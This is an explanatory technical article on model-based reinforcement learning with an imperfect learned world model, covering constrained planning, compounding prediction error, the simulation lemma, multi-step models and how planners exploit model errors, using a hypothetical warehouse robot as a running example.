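# Model-based reinforcement learning when the learned model is wrong: how planning fails and when to fall back on a policy

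## Learned models, planners and fallback policies

In reinforcement learning, a controller, called the agent, learns from experience how to act. After each action, the environment changes and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well the action went. Over many repetitions, the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent also learns to predict what its actions will do and uses those predictions to choose between them. The main attraction of this approach is that it needs less data. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, reports that strong agents without such a model need millions of frames to master Atari video games that people pick up in minutes, and that OpenAI's robot hand needed 100 years of simulated experience to learn to manipulate a Rubik's cube. A machine that can injure someone cannot gather that much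 experience by trial and error.

A learned model's predictions can be wrong, and a wrong prediction can make a dangerous action look harmless. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot approaching a partly hidden obstacle. The robot's internal state loses the obstacle's position, so the model predicts a clear path and the planner picks it. A delay in execution then leaves too little time to stop. The planner's search works properly in this example, but it relies on false predictions.

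Most of what follows uses a simpler, hypothetical robot. It drives on wheels among obstacles at a top speed of 2 m/s, chooses a new action every 0.1 s and can brake at 2 m/s². At full speed it travels 0.2 m between decisions, and stopping takes 2/2 = 1 s and 2²/(2·2) = 1 m. These figures ignore sensor delay and slippery floors, both of which would lengthen the stop.

### The constrained decision problem

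The state $s_t$ is what the agent needs to know at time $t$ to predict what comes next. For the robot, this is its position, heading and speed, and where the obstacles are. The action $a_t$ is a command to the motors and the steering. The environment then moves to a new state according to a transition rule $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ that the agent does not know. The reward $R(s_t,a_t)$ measures progress on the task, such as metres gained towards a goal. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

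Safety could enter as a large negative reward, and many early designs handle it that way. An example in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows the weakness: with a penalty of −100 for a collision, an agent may still choose to collide if it expects to earn more than that elsewhere, or if its estimate of future reward is off. The usual remedy is a second number, the safety cost $C(s_t,a_t)\ge 0$, which records violations and nothing else. For the robot, let it be 1 for a collision, which ends the run, and 0 otherwise. Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, state the resulting problem in its standard form, the constrained Markov decision process. The agent seeks the policy that maximises the expected return

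$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R(s_0,a_0)+\gamma R(s_1,a_1)+\gamma^{2}R(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\big]$$

while keeping the expected cost within a limit $d$:

$$J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[C(s_0,a_0)+\gamma_c C(s_1,a_1)+\gamma_c^{2}C(s_2,a_2)+\cdots\big]\le d.$$

The discount factors $\gamma$ and $\gamma_c$ lie between 0 and 1 and make later events count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$ and ten decisions a second, a reward ten seconds away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

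The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, so a controller can satisfy the constraint and still collide in some runs. If $\gamma_c$ is close to 1, a limit of $d=0.1$ allows roughly one collision in ten runs. In the process-control example in *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), the cost counts excursions above a maximum temperature, and the constraint also bounds their average over many episodes without ruling out any single one. A claim that a controller "satisfies its safety constraint" is therefore hard to judge until $d$ is converted into collisions per run or per hour.

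Both sums also refer to the real environment. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines return and cost under the true, unknown dynamics. A planner can compute them only inside its learned model, so a plan that respects the cost limit in the model may break it on the factory floor.

### World model, critic and policy

A world model is a learned function that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the narrow definition common in reinforcement learning, a learned transition function and a reward predictor. Wang and colleagues' model also predicts the safety cost, which a planner needs to stay within a cost limit. Training is ordinary curve-fitting, in which the learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that its predictions assign high probability to the next states in recorded transitions.

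Feeding the model's output back in as its next input produces an imagined trajectory, called a rollout. The horizon $H$ is the number of steps in the rollout. Every prediction after the first starts from a predicted state, so errors can build up, a problem called compounding error.

When the input is a camera image, predicting every pixel is slow and mostly unnecessary. Many world models therefore use an encoder, a network that turns recent observations into a compact latent state $z_t$, and predict the next latent state instead. The information the latent state retains depends on what it was trained to predict. Wang and colleagues observe that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in a variable that determines whether an action is safe. A box just off the robot's usual route, for example, hardly affects its progress, so a latent state trained mainly to predict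 reward might omit it.

Latyshev and colleagues note that an accurate model of dangerous situations requires data from such situations, which a careful agent avoids. The model will therefore tend to have the least data near a collision.

A critic is a learned estimate of long-run reward or cost. The reward critic $Q(s,a)$ estimates the discounted reward that the agent will collect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy $\pi$. After a transition with reward $r$ to state $s'$, the algorithm moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))$, the reward just received plus the critic's own discounted estimate for the next state. A cost critic $Q^c(s,a)$ learns in the same way from safety costs. Because each estimate depends on another estimate, a critic can be wrong in states the agent has seldom visited, with no indication that its estimate is unreliable.

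The remaining part is the model-free policy, a learned mapping from state to action that uses no rollouts or search when it acts. In the robot, it maps the current state directly to a steering and motor command. "Model-free" describes only how the policy acts, so a world model may still have helped train it. Whether one did is important when the policy serves as a fallback.

### Model predictive control, step by step

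The planner is the procedure that searches over action sequences by rolling out the world model while the agent acts. It is usually a form of model predictive control. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) traces this method to the chemical industry of the 1970s, where engineers had hard limits on quantities such as temperature and processes slow enough to leave time for computation. Those engineers optimised over models written as equations. When the model is a neural network, a common way to search is the cross-entropy method. Murphy describes this method, which works as follows for the robot.

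1. The controller measures the current state and, if the model uses one, computes the latent state.
2. The planner draws a batch of action sequences, say 500 sequences of $H$ actions each, from a Gaussian distribution with a mean and a spread for every step.
3. It rolls each sequence out through the world model and obtains predicted states, rewards and safety costs.
4. It scores each sequence by predicted return and sets aside those whose predicted cost exceeds a limit.
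5. It keeps the best few, refits the mean and spread of the Gaussian to them, and draws a new batch. After several rounds the samples crowd around one plan.
6. The robot executes the first action of that plan and nothing more.
7. A tenth of a second later the controller measures the state again and replans. A popular variant, model predictive path integral control, shifts the old plan forward by one step and starts the new search from there.

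Discarding the rest of the plan after each step lets the planner use new measurements. If the model mispredicts what happens eight steps ahead, the robot has seven new measurements in which to detect the error. This gives less protection to a vehicle that needs ten steps to stop, because it may detect the error too late to stop in time. The search weakens the protection further, because with five rounds of 500 sequences the planner compares 2,500 predicted futures per decision and acts on one of the best-scoring. If the model is too optimistic about a handful of them, the planner is likely to choose one of those, a tendency known as model exploitation.

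The planner can also choose badly when the model is correct, because it fixes all $H$ actions in advance and ignores what the agent will observe along the way. Murphy gives a two-move example in which going up leads, with equal chance, to one of two places. In each place, a different second move earns 30 and the other earns nothing. Any fixed plan that begins with "up" earns 15 on average, so the planner goes down for a sure 20. An agent that went up and chose its second move after seeing where it was would earn 30 every time. Replanning after the first move doesn't help, because the agent has already gone down.

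The finite horizon causes a different failure, again with a perfect model. Gammelli and colleagues describe a car whose controller brakes too late because it plans only a short way ahead. The robot has the same problem with a horizon of three steps, or 0.3 s. A full-speed rollout covers 0.6 m, so an obstacle straight ahead adds no cost to any rollout until less than 0.6 m remains. The robot needs 1 m to stop, so if it brakes from 0.6 m it hits the obstacle at $\sqrt{4-2\cdot 2\cdot 0.6}\approx 1.3$ m/s. A horizon of eleven steps would prevent this for a stationary obstacle, because the ten steps after the first action cover the full second of braking, but the model would then have to be accurate over all eleven.

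A critic at the end of the plan offers another way out. The planner adds up predicted rewards $\hat r$ for $H$ steps and lets the critic stand in for everything beyond:

$$J^{M}=\hat r_{t}+\gamma\,\hat r_{t+1}+\cdots+\gamma^{H-1}\,\hat r_{t+H-1}+\gamma^{H}\,\hat Q(z_{t+H},a_{t+H}).$$

The predicted cost $J_c^M$ has the same form, with predicted safety costs and the cost critic in place of rewards and the reward critic. Suppose the robot is 1.2 m from the obstacle and still plans only three steps ahead. If it continues at full speed, the rollout ends 0.6 m from the obstacle at 2 m/s, before contact but too late to stop. If it brakes at once, the rollout ends 0.69 m away at 1.4 m/s, and the robot needs 0.49 m to stop. A good cost critic assigns a high cost to the first end state and a low cost to the second, so the planner brakes in time despite its short horizon. This depends on the critic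 having learned that difference in a region where data are scarce.

### Planning while acting, and training in imagination

An agent can use a learned model to plan when it needs to act, or to train a policy beforehand. Murphy calls the first use decision-time planning and the second background planning. In background planning, the current policy acts inside the model, and the imagined trajectories become training data for the policy and its critic. Decision-time planning is slower, but the designer can change the reward or add a constraint, such as a newly closed aisle, without retraining a policy. Background planning does the computation during training, so the resulting policy can react immediately.

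DreamerV3, a background-planning agent, fits a latent world model to real experience and then improves its policy and critic on imagined trajectories. DayDreamer extends the approach to physical robots. *Physical AI* (2026) describes both systems and makes the safety-relevant distinction that model error affects the next action when an agent plans at decision time, but affects the policy and critic when it trains on imagined trajectories.

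Suppose the robot's world model wrongly predicts that the robot will clear a certain corner by a few centimetres. In imagined runs, cutting the corner saves time and incurs no penalty, so the critic learns to value the shortcut and the policy learns to take it. Once deployed, the robot follows the policy without consulting the model, and it cuts the corner. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) attributes this kind of failure in DreamerV3 agents to a lack of self-correction. An agent that keeps collecting data with its own policy visits the places where the model is wrong, and the new data correct the model there. This can't happen when the agent learns from a fixed dataset. Even with continued data collection, a safety-critical machine may have to collide with something to get the data that correct its model.

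A policy that acts without the model can therefore still depend on it. In Latyshev and colleagues' controller, the training loss evaluates the policy on latent states predicted by the world model, and the policy and planner share an encoder. If the encoder fails to represent an obstacle, neither the policy nor the planner can account for it. The paper describes the policy as unaffected by the world model's prediction uncertainty, but this is true only when the policy acts, not while it is trained. A policy trained only on real transitions avoids errors in imagined dynamics, but it may also perform poorly where the data it shares with the model are sparse.

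### Three responses to a distrusted plan

When something suggests that the current plan rests on bad predictions, the controller can do one of three rather different things.

The agent can keep using the planner but shorten its horizon, perhaps from eleven steps to three. This discards the predictions most exposed to compounding error, and more of the plan's score then comes from the critic. Shortening the horizon does not help if the model is already wrong about the next tenth of a second.

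The agent can take the learned policy's action. This skips the rollout and still pursues the task, so the robot keeps driving. Murphy cites a method called Unified RL, which uses the model-based policy only when the agent is confident that it is better and otherwise falls back to a model-free one. He calls this the safer approach, but he is referring to the risk of losing reward. Protecting against collisions requires a policy that is also trained with the safety cost, like the one Latyshev and colleagues use in their controller, SPOWL.

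The agent can instead perform an emergency manoeuvre, which for the robot is full braking in a straight line. This abandons the task and needs no learned prediction of reward or distant states, but it does need enough room to stop. A state is recoverable if the fallback, meaning whichever controller or action takes over, can still avoid the failure from there. For a robot heading straight at a stationary obstacle at 2 m/s, the boundary of the recoverable states is 1 m from the obstacle. Stopping must also be safe, as it is for a warehouse cart but not for an aeroplane in flight.

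Trying these options in order, from least to most inconvenient, uses up distance the robot may need for braking. If it begins to doubt its model 1.4 m from an obstacle and makes two more decisions at full speed using shorter plans, it has exactly 1 m left and must brake at once.

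## Measuring how prediction error grows with the horizon

How far ahead a planner can usefully look depends on the size of the world model's one-step error and on how that error changes when the model makes its next prediction from the inaccurate state. A short derivation separates the two effects so that a designer can measure each one.

### The error recursion

Let $f(s,a)$ be the real next state and $\hat f(s,a)$ the model's prediction, leaving randomness aside for now. The real robot and the rollout start from the same state and take the same actions. After $t$ steps they are a distance $e_t=\|\hat s_t-s_t\|$ apart. Adding and subtracting $\hat f(s_t,a_t)$, the prediction the model would have made from the true state, gives

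$$e_{t+1}\le\|\hat f(\hat s_t,a_t)-\hat f(s_t,a_t)\|+\|\hat f(s_t,a_t)-f(s_t,a_t)\|.$$

The last term is the one-step error. The term before it compares two predictions of the same model from two different states. Suppose the one-step error never exceeds $\varepsilon$, and the model never stretches the gap between two states by more than a factor $L$, its Lipschitz constant. Then

$$e_{t+1}\le L\,e_t+\varepsilon .$$

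Since $e_0=0$, the bound is $\varepsilon$ after one step, $\varepsilon+L\varepsilon$ after two, and after $H$ steps

$$e_H\le\varepsilon\,(1+L+\cdots+L^{H-1})=\varepsilon\,\frac{L^{H}-1}{L-1},$$

or simply $H\varepsilon$ when $L=1$. For the robot, with a one-step error of 1 cm and ten steps a second:

| Stretch factor $L$ | Bound after 10 steps (1 s) | Bound after 30 steps (3 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5 cm | 9.6 cm |
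| 1.0 | 10 cm | 30 cm |
| 1.1 | 16 cm | 1.6 m |

At $L=0.9$ the bound never passes 10 cm, however long the rollout. Better training helps less at $L=1.1$ than at $L=1$. If the robot can tolerate an error of 10 cm, halving the one-step error to 0.5 cm increases the number of steps the bound allows from 7 to 11 at $L=1.1$, and from 10 to 20 at $L=1$.

$L$ depends largely on the machine. Friction brings two slightly different swings of a hanging pendulum together, so $L$ is below 1. Two slightly different tilts of an upright pole move apart, so $L$ is above 1. Contact can make $L$ much larger. Suppose two copies of the robot drive side by side at 2 m/s, their paths 1 cm apart, and one hits a box and stops while the other passes. A tenth of a second later they are about 20 cm apart, a stretch factor of 20. A single $L$ large enough to cover this case would make the bound too loose to be useful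 on open floor, so a designer should measure error growth region by region.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved the bound for random transitions too. They measure the gap between two distributions by the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Their $L$ is the smaller of the model's stretch factor and the real system's. Using the real system's factor requires the one-step error to stay below $\varepsilon$ at the imagined states, some of which the robot may never have visited. The bound is tight for linear systems without randomness, but elsewhere it can be far larger than the actual error, since errors in different steps may cancel and the distance between most pairs of states stretches by less than the full factor.

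A designer can estimate the stretch on held-out data. Bhand and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, take pairs of latent states, roll both forward 20 steps under the same actions, and divide the final distance by the initial one. They report the 95th percentile of this ratio. On Pendulum, a small simulated control task, it was 2.5, and an extra training loss on multi-step predictions reduced it to 1.7. On CartPole, which requires balancing a pole on a cart, it stayed near 3. Spread evenly over 20 steps, 1.7 and 3 correspond to factors of about 1.03 and 1.06 per step. These are estimates from 240 pairs, and the 5% of pairs that stretch most exceed them. A low ratio also doesn't show that a model is accurate. A model that ignores whether a box is present makes the same prediction either way, so it has a small $L$ and a large $\varepsilon$. Bhand and Joshi warn that their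 planning test on Pendulum does not support the idea that less stretch means better returns.

### The simulation lemma

A planner compares returns, so prediction error matters through its effect on predicted return. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) shows that a one-step transition error can produce a return error that grows with the square of the horizon, while an error in the reward model adds up only linearly. When $L=1$, the state is off by up to $\varepsilon$ after one step, $2\varepsilon$ after two, and so on. Each state error distorts a reward, so the total return error grows like $1+2+\cdots+H$.

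The classical result of this kind is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on efficient exploration. It measures model error in probabilities, with no notion of distance between states. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give it with its constants:

$$\big|V^{\pi}(s)-\hat V^{\pi}(s)\big|\le\frac{\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

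Here $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted return of policy $\pi$ from state $s$ in the real environment, $\hat V^\pi(s)$ is the same quantity inside the model, and $\varepsilon_R$ bounds the error in expected reward. $\varepsilon_T$ is the sum of the absolute differences between true and predicted probabilities over all next states. A model that puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next states has $\varepsilon_T=0.02$, because that 1% is counted once where it is missing and again where it is added. The 2 in the denominator corrects for this double counting.

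The bound depends on four assumptions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, which caps any return at $1/(1-\gamma)$ and supplies one of the two factors of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the last term. The model and the environment share the same states and actions, which is false if the latent state omits an obstacle. The limits $\varepsilon_T$ and $\varepsilon_R$ hold in every state and for every policy, which an average over held-out data can't establish. The same policy runs in the model and the environment. If the agent computes the best policy for its model and runs it in the environment, Lobel and Parr show that it can fall short of the environment's best policy by up to twice the bound.

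With $\gamma=0.99$, no reward error and 1% of probability misplaced, the bound comes to 99. The largest possible return is 100, so the lemma tells the designer almost nothing. Lobel and Parr trace this looseness to the standard proof, which lets a fresh 1% go wrong at every step until more than the whole probability is misplaced. They track the overlap between the true and predicted state distributions instead. At least a fraction $1-\varepsilon_T/2$ of it survives each step, which leads to

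$$\big|V^{\pi}(s)-\hat V^{\pi}(s)\big|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\varepsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon_T/2)}.$$

With the same numbers, the bound is now about 50. Lobel and Parr construct an example that reaches the bound exactly, so it cannot be tightened under these assumptions.

The overlap argument also bounds the error in predicted collision risk. If a collision ends the run, the true and predicted probabilities of a collision within $H$ steps differ by at most $1-(1-\varepsilon_T/2)^H$. When $\varepsilon_T/2$ is 1%, this bound is 10 percentage points over the eleven steps needed to cover a full stop, and 63 points over ten seconds. An eleven-step plan with a predicted collision risk of zero could therefore have a true risk of one in ten.

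The lemma isn't useful for deterministic models, which are common. If the robot will certainly be at one point and the model predicts with certainty a point 1 cm away, the two distributions don't overlap, so $\varepsilon_T$ takes its maximum value of 2, as it would for a prediction on the far side of the warehouse. Asadi and his co-authors chose the Wasserstein distance for this reason. Their bound on the return error is finite only if $\gamma L<1$, which rules out $L=1.1$ at $\gamma=0.99$. It also assumes that reward changes gradually with the state, so it doesn't cover a collision cost that jumps from 0 to 1 on contact.

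### Jiang's objection

Practitioners often give compounding error as the reason why model-based methods fail. Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, doubts that explanation. He starts from a version of the simulation lemma that uses an average in place of a worst case:

$$\big|J(\pi)-J_M(\pi)\big|\le\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi}\Big[\big\|\hat P(\cdot\mid s,a)-P(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\|_1\Big].$$

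$J_M(\pi)$ is the policy's return in the model, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return, and the average is over the states and actions that the policy meets in the real environment. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as an effective horizon, which is 100 steps at $\gamma=0.99$. Jiang measures the error relative to $V_{\max}$, so it grows linearly with this horizon. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls compounding error "horizon-squared", and both descriptions can fit the same bound because $V_{\max}$ itself grows with the horizon.

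He points out that almost every method that learns from single transitions, including many model-free ones, accumulates error at least linearly. When the task is to find a good policy, error often grows quadratically in popular model-free methods but only linearly in the model-based one. Error may therefore still accumulate if a designer replaces the model with a critic.

If accumulation is no worse, the trouble may lie in the one-step error and in the loss used to train the model. The lemma requires a small error in probabilities. In theory, training a probabilistic model by maximum likelihood achieves this if the model class contains the true dynamics and the data cover what the policy will do. Deep reinforcement learning more often trains a deterministic model to minimise the squared distance between the predicted and actual next state, and a small squared distance does not imply a small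 error in probabilities. Jiang cites 2017 work by Talvitie in which models trained on raw pixels produced images that the real system could never generate, after which their predictions became badly wrong. A model with a small probability error would mostly produce observations that the real system could generate.

Squared distance is still a justified loss in some problems. Jiang's sufficient condition is that the policy's value inside the model changes gradually with the state, so that a 1 cm prediction error changes the value only a little. Standard linear control problems meet this condition. The robot's task doesn't meet it near an obstacle, where a 1 cm difference determines whether the robot clips a corner.

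Jiang offers this as one possible explanation, and it is compatible with the recursion. The recursion tracks distance, which can grow exponentially when $L>1$. Because the lemma measures error in probability instead, a deterministic prediction that is slightly off already counts as completely wrong, and its error cannot grow further. For a deterministic model, the one-step error that the lemma takes as given in effect already includes the exponential growth.

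Before blaming a long horizon, someone building a controller should count how many single predictions are impossible, such as those that put a robot inside a wall or above its top speed. The designer can also shift a predicted state by 1 cm and measure how much the predicted cost changes. This tests the smoothness condition directly, because the condition concerns the learned model, which the designer can inspect. Where outcomes are random, a probabilistic model is safer than one trained on squared distance. If a person in the aisle steps left or right with equal chance, the prediction with the smallest squared error puts them in the middle, and a planner may then treat both sides as free.

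Training on multi-step reward predictions can still select a wrong model over the true one. In a small counterexample from Jiang, the environment moves to one of two states with equal probability, and a different action earns the reward in each. A wrong model that always predicts a third, intermediate state has an expected loss of 1/4, while the true model has 1/2, so training selects the wrong one. That model values the best policy at half its true return.

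### The measurement

To learn how a particular model behaves, the designer can compare rollouts with recorded reality. For the robot this takes six steps.

1. Set aside whole runs before training. Consecutive moments of one run are nearly identical, so a random split of single transitions puts near-copies of the test data into the training set.
2. Pick many starting moments in those runs and give the model the true state. A latent model gets the real observations up to that moment.
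3. Feed in the recorded actions, without correcting the model along the way, up to the longest horizon that the planner will use.
4. At every step, compute the error in position, heading and speed separately, in physical units. Keep its sign, since predicting too much clearance is more dangerous than predicting too little. Compare predicted with recorded safety cost as well.
5. Plot the median and the 95th percentile against the horizon, with separate curves for each region (open floor, narrow aisles, wet patches) and each type of action (cruising, turning, hard braking).
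6. Repeat the whole procedure on actions that the planner chooses.

The separate curves matter because an average can hide large errors in rare situations. If hard braking makes up 2% of the recorded data and the model misplaces the robot by 30 cm there, this adds only 0.6 cm to the mean error. Long runs of one action are even rarer when actions are random. In another of Jiang's examples, a wrong model differs from the truth only if the agent takes one particular action, out of two, at every step. Random actions produce that sequence with probability $(1/2)^H$, about one in a million for 20 steps. A log of random motor commands may also contain no complete emergency stop, so the designer should record some on purpose.

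The error curve may rise because errors are compounding or because the robot has reached a part of the run that is harder to predict. To tell these causes apart, the designer restarts the model from the true state at each later moment and plots the one-step error. *A comparative study of accuracy and rollout stability of temporal surrogate models* (2026) similarly measures one-step bias separately from the amplification of small disturbances in neural simulators of physical processes.

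One-step error alone is a poor guide for choosing a model. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) tested three versions of one world model on a navigation task, using the same 50 episodes for each setting. The version with the lowest held-out one-step error was the worst of the three for long-horizon planning. The paper suggests that a more accurate model gave the planner a sharper objective and so drove it towards near-maximal actions, but this is a conjecture about a single task. It also reports error relative to a baseline that predicts no movement. This baseline is useful for the robot too, because a model that can't beat it has learned little.

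It also matters which variables the error is measured on. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) compares models that have the same total error but distribute it differently between variables that affect the decision and variables that don't. Multi-step error on the relevant variables predicted planning success better than total error did. For collision avoidance, those variables are the distance to obstacles and the closing speed. A latent model needs a way to decode them, because the distance between two latent states is not in physical units.

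The sixth step requires executing actions that the robot never took, in a simulator or under controlled conditions, because a log doesn't contain their outcomes. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) shows how to do this by executing recorded actions, simple hand-built sequences such as constant or random commands, and candidates from the planner's first and last rounds of search, all from the same starting state, in 144 episodes per task. Choosing by the model's score beat choosing at random on three of four tasks, but on those three the score ranked the planner's final candidates least well. An error curve from recorded actions can therefore understate the model's error during planning, partly because the search favours actions that the model wrongly rates too highly.

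Prediction-error curves should cover the whole period in which a decision could cause harm. Wang and colleagues point out that a rollout that is accurate and useful over a few steps doesn't show that a safety condition holds over a longer period, because consequences beyond the reliable horizon still matter to the decision.

### What drives the growth

In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) made an early systematic study of how prediction error changes with the horizon. They trained neural networks on artificial linear systems whose stability they set with a single eigenvalue, $\rho$. Disturbances eventually die out when $\rho$ is below 1 and grow when it is above 1. The error soon levelled off for clearly stable systems. Accuracy fell quickly as $\rho$ approached 1, and above 1 the predictions diverged too fast to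 plot.

Other suspected causes mattered less. More random noise in the system made predictions worse overall but didn't make them diverge faster. Increasing the number of state variables from 3 to as many as 81 also left the rate of compounding roughly unchanged, as long as the underlying dynamics stayed comparable. The type of model mattered on simulated robots, but no type was best everywhere, so Lambert and colleagues advise testing several on each new machine. Using a squared-error loss on the linear systems is close to the case that Jiang considers justified, but the error still exploded once the system was unstable, so the training loss can't fully explain why state error grows.

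They also found that error often levels off on simulated robots, usually after the predictions have become useless for control. Even when the error curve is flat, judging whether a model is safe to plan with requires checking how large the error is. On data from a real 27-gram quadrotor, models trained at a lower control frequency predicted better, even though each of their steps covered more time. Horizons should therefore be compared in seconds when the step length differs.

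Later studies find that the design of the model has more influence than these experiments suggest. In *SmallWorlds* (2025), the error of a model called MoSim, which computes each state only from the one before, was low over short rollouts but grew exponentially over long ones. Three other models deteriorated much less. *SmallWorlds* tentatively suggests that these models gradually lose the details of the situation and predict from the general dynamics instead. That would keep the error moderate but be little help in avoiding a particular box. On one task, errors fell as the horizon grew, probably because a spinning object came to rest.

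*Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (2026) connects such differences to the recursion. It examines how a model's one-step prediction responds to a small change in its input, which is the local version of $L$. Networks that output the next state directly can amplify small errors at every step and diverge. Networks that output a rate of change, which a numerical integrator uses to compute the next state, neither amplified nor damped these errors. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) instead normalises the values inside the network, which limits the size of each predicted change, so a rollout can drift at most linearly with its length. Both designs keep predictions from diverging, but neither guarantees that the remaining error is small enough for planning.

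### Multi-step models

Another approach is to avoid feeding the model's predictions back into it. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) train $H$ separate functions. The $h$-th function takes the current true state and the next $h$ actions and predicts the state after those actions. To predict the robot's position one second (ten steps) ahead, the planner calls the tenth function once. A one-step model would need ten calls, nine of them starting from its own output. When a policy chooses the actions, it uses the intermediate predictions to choose each next action, but the model still makes every prediction from the original state.

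For an environment without randomness, using a multi-step model instead of a one-step model shrinks the main term of the bound on return error from $H(H-1)/2$ to $H-1$ times the same constant. With eleven steps, the multiplier falls from 55 to 10. A smaller term remains quadratic because longer action sequences are harder to learn from the same data. When used to help train a critic, the multi-step model with a maximum look-ahead of eight steps matched or beat the one-step model on three standard simulated tasks, averaged over 100 runs.

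More recent designs use one network for all horizons. *Parallel Predictive World Models for Accurate and Efficient Long-Horizon Planning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts a span of future states in one pass and lets the internal representations of those states influence each other before it outputs them. The paper compares this model with LeWM, a recursive one, using the same latent representation for both. On Push-T, a task of pushing a block to a target, LeWM's mean squared error was 0.031 over the first five steps and 0.185 over the first fifteen, compared with 0.019 and 0.095 for the parallel model. Planning with the parallel model was also more than three times as fast on average over four tasks.

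These averages understate the error at the end of the rollout. The published figures imply an error over steps 11 to 15 of about 0.36 for LeWM and 0.19 for the parallel model, in each case at least ten times the error over the first five steps. The parallel model's error was about half as large at that range but grew almost as steeply. Direct prediction also isn't always more accurate. On a reaching task in the same comparison, an earlier parallel model without interaction between future states had nearly three times the error of recursive LeWM over fifteen steps.

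Multi-step models need more computation and broader data than one-step models. Training $H$ functions takes about $H$ times the computation of training one, although total running time in the 2019 experiments less than doubled. The data must cover sequences of actions, and just three commands (brake, hold speed, accelerate) give 177,147 different sequences of eleven. A one-step model can assemble any of these from single steps it has learned well. Feng and colleagues cite theoretical work by Somalwar and others on this trade-off. Direct prediction helps when the model can't represent the true dynamics or the observations omit part of the state, but a one-step model that can represent the dynamics may make better use of the data.

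Separately trained functions can also make inconsistent predictions. One might place the robot in front of a box after five steps and another beyond the box after six, with no collision in between. A planner that adds up safety penalties along the path needs a check for such jumps, such as a limit on the distance between consecutive predicted positions (20 cm for this robot).

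## Testing whether the planner exploits the model's errors

A world model can predict held-out data well and still lead the planner to bad actions. Training minimises the average error over recorded transitions, but control depends on the few predictions that determine which plan the planner chooses. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, named this problem objective mismatch and measured it on two simulated tasks.

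### Accurate models that control badly

"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" reports an experiment with 1,000 models trained for CartPole and 2,400 for half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The experiment compared the likelihood each model gave to recorded next states with the reward a planner earned using that model. When likelihood was measured on recordings of expert behaviour, planners tended to earn more with higher-likelihood models, though with wide scatter. There was no clear trend when it was measured on data spread over the whole range of states and actions.

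On CartPole, reward and validation error also reached their best values at very different points in training. Some models were already controlling worse while their validation error was still slowly improving, so a designer who keeps the version with the lowest validation error may discard one that controls better.

In their most direct experiment, Lambert and colleagues took a CartPole model with which the planner earned a reward of 176, close to the maximum of about 180. They altered only the model's last layer, which holds about 1% of its parameters, and searched for changes that lowered the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 and the likelihood rose slightly. Along an expert run, the planner chose nearly the same controls with the altered model as with the original, except around one moment. A small change to a good model can therefore make planning much worse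 without reducing the likelihood, but the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the researchers searched for one deliberately.

Weighting the training loss towards transitions near the best trajectory improved control when data were scarce. But a designer rarely knows that trajectory in advance, and models trained too close to it were not robust when the planner strayed. Validation error tracked reward slightly better when it was computed on whole stretches of a run instead of on shuffled transitions, and this change takes almost no effort to adopt.

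Later work has produced many partial remedies. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys them and still describes how best to train the model as unresolved. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that the mismatch is often tolerable on a single fixed task, where the model only has to be accurate in the places its agent visits, but becomes critical when the environment changes. An example would be a warehouse where the shelves are moved.

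### Why the model overrates the winning plan

Model exploitation can arise even when the model's errors are unbiased. Let candidate plan $i$ have true return $J_i$ and predicted return $\hat J_i=J_i+\epsilon_i$, where the errors $\epsilon_i$ are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The model then overrates a plan as often as it underrates one. Suppose also that all $N$ candidates are equally good. The planner picks the candidate with the largest error, so the model overrates the winner by

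$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_N)\big]\le\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

The exact value is about $1.5\sigma$ for 10 candidates, $2.5\sigma$ for 100 and $3.2\sigma$ for 1,000.

Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect in business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If three options are each worth 0 and their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so a manager who trusts it should expect disappointment. Real options usually differ in value. In a 2007 correction to the paper's figures, Smith and Winkler confirm that the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, because a good option can then rank highest because of its true value.

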